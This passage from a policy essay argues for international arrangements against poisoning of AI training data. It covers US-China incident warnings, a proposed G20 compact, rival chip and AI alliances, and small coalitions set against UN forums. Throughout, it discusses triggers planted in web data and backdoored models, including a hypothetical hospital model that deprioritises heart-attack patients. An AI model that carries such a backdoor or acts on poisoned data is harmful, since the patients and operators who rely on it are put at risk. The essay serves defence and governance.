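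According to EconoTimes, Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents "involving its models". Read narrowly, that phrase would exclude the most useful warning about poisoning. If an American laboratory found a trigger in Common Crawl, the poison would be in web pages rather than an American model, and it might not have harmed anyone yet. The two governments should therefore define an incident to include credible evidence of poison in data that developers in both countries use. They could test the channel with a harmless notice about an altered file, so that officials on both sides could practise before a real emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues more broadly that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

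A narrow pledge could follow if the channel worked. Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on vulnerabilities both countries share, and corrupted public data is a good example. Both governments have warned their people about it. Two countries could also adjust the wording far more easily than 193, and others could join later, as they did with the 2015 pledge on commercial theft.

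Other disputes could easily get in the way. Before the summit, Beijing wanted to reopen discussion of American controls on chip exports, according to Stan's *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (2026). Washington wanted to raise its complaint that Chinese companies copy American models. *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that American officials had also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. Companies could usefully exchange fingerprints of poisoned pages that way, but they can't promise what their governments' spies will do.

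The American government has also set limits on where such talks may lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A pledge between two governments with no new body to enforce it would probably stay within that limit, but a permanent investigating agency would not.

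### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the year to agree common principles on AI. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes his proposed Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

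One extra sentence in the part on incident reporting could cover poisoned data by asking governments to warn affected developers abroad. The compact's safety checks might also include looking for backdoors in models that hospitals or power companies use. Britain would have to state this explicitly, because human control and poisoning are different problems. In the hospital case, the doctors had full authority to overrule the model but didn't know for a year that they should.

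The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia as well as large importers of AI, such as Brazil and Indonesia, so its support would matter, but each of them could also weaken the text. In September, the United States urged the group to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, The Jerusalem Post reports. Washington might still accept a voluntary arrangement for warnings if Britain presented it as security cooperation, since the United States has agreed to something similar with China.

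The G20 would be more likely to adopt the pledge if the United States and China had already accepted it. No two major powers had first agreed to the financial-data promise that the group passed over in 2017. Britain's plans are at an early stage, and a compact covering human control, safety testing and sabotage together could be too vague to guide anyone.

### Rival clubs

The United States and China are also building separate groups of partners. Pax Silica, the American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. It will probably be based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July, compared with Pax Silica's 24 signatories.

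Neither Pax Silica nor the World AI Cooperation Organization was created to deal with poisoned data, but both could help with poisoning by supply. Pax Silica plans a system to record the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with a trial in Panama's ports and customs. Models that ministries download don't pass through customs, so Pax Silica's members would need a separate record of who trained and changed each model. They could begin by publishing signed fingerprints of models that a member's laboratory had tested. The World AI Cooperation Organization could do the same for the Chinese models that many of its likely members will use.

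Separate systems would tempt each group to certify its own companies' models and cast doubt on its rival's for commercial gain. An importing country could not easily tell whether a warning was about security or meant to win sales. The remedy would be for laboratories in both groups to run the same tests on the same models, so that each group could repeat the other's work instead of having to trust its conclusions. In July, a Chinese research academy took a small step in this direction by inviting organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating AI models, as Tanner and colleagues describe.

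### A few states or all of them?

A small coalition is the best place to start a joint procedure. Allied governments already exchange intelligence, and their cyber agencies have written advice on training data together. Without waiting for a UN consensus, they could agree to preserve evidence within days and choose laboratories to repeat tests. At its June 2026 summit, the G7 discussed one part of such a procedure, sharing information about AI incidents. The group is also small enough for officials to know their counterparts.

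However, a coalition of allies can't do much to restrain attacks. Britain, Canada and Japan, for example, are already very unlikely to poison one another's medical data, so a promise not to do so would change little. A pledge has to include states that might otherwise carry out attacks, which makes the US-China talks a more promising place for it than the G7. The United States and China could leave the pledge open to other states, which could sign the same text without joining either country's coalition.

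Universal forums are slow, but they are the right place to decide what the existing norms mean. An accused government would find it harder to dismiss a definition it had accepted at the UN than one its accusers had written among themselves, although it could still dispute the evidence. Importing countries would also have a say there, whereas a US-China agreement might protect the data those two governments care about and leave out, for example, the Swahili text that a Kenyan hospital's model depends on.

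No forum looks ready for a treaty. The Global Mechanism includes the states a treaty would need, but they disagree over whether new binding rules are necessary. A treaty among allies would be quicker, but it would mostly bind states that are not the main concern. Negotiations might also delay simpler measures if governments refused to agree on warnings until they had agreed on the law.

Coalitions could avoid one of their drawbacks by warning affected developers outside the group. Chinese models have users all over the world, including in allied countries. If an American laboratory found the 400 pages and told only American and British companies, a hospital in Rome that used a model from Shenzhen could keep sending heart-attack patients to the back of the queue. That risk is a reason to warn outsiders, even though doing so might occasionally help a rival company repair its model and an intelligence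 agency might prefer to keep quiet.
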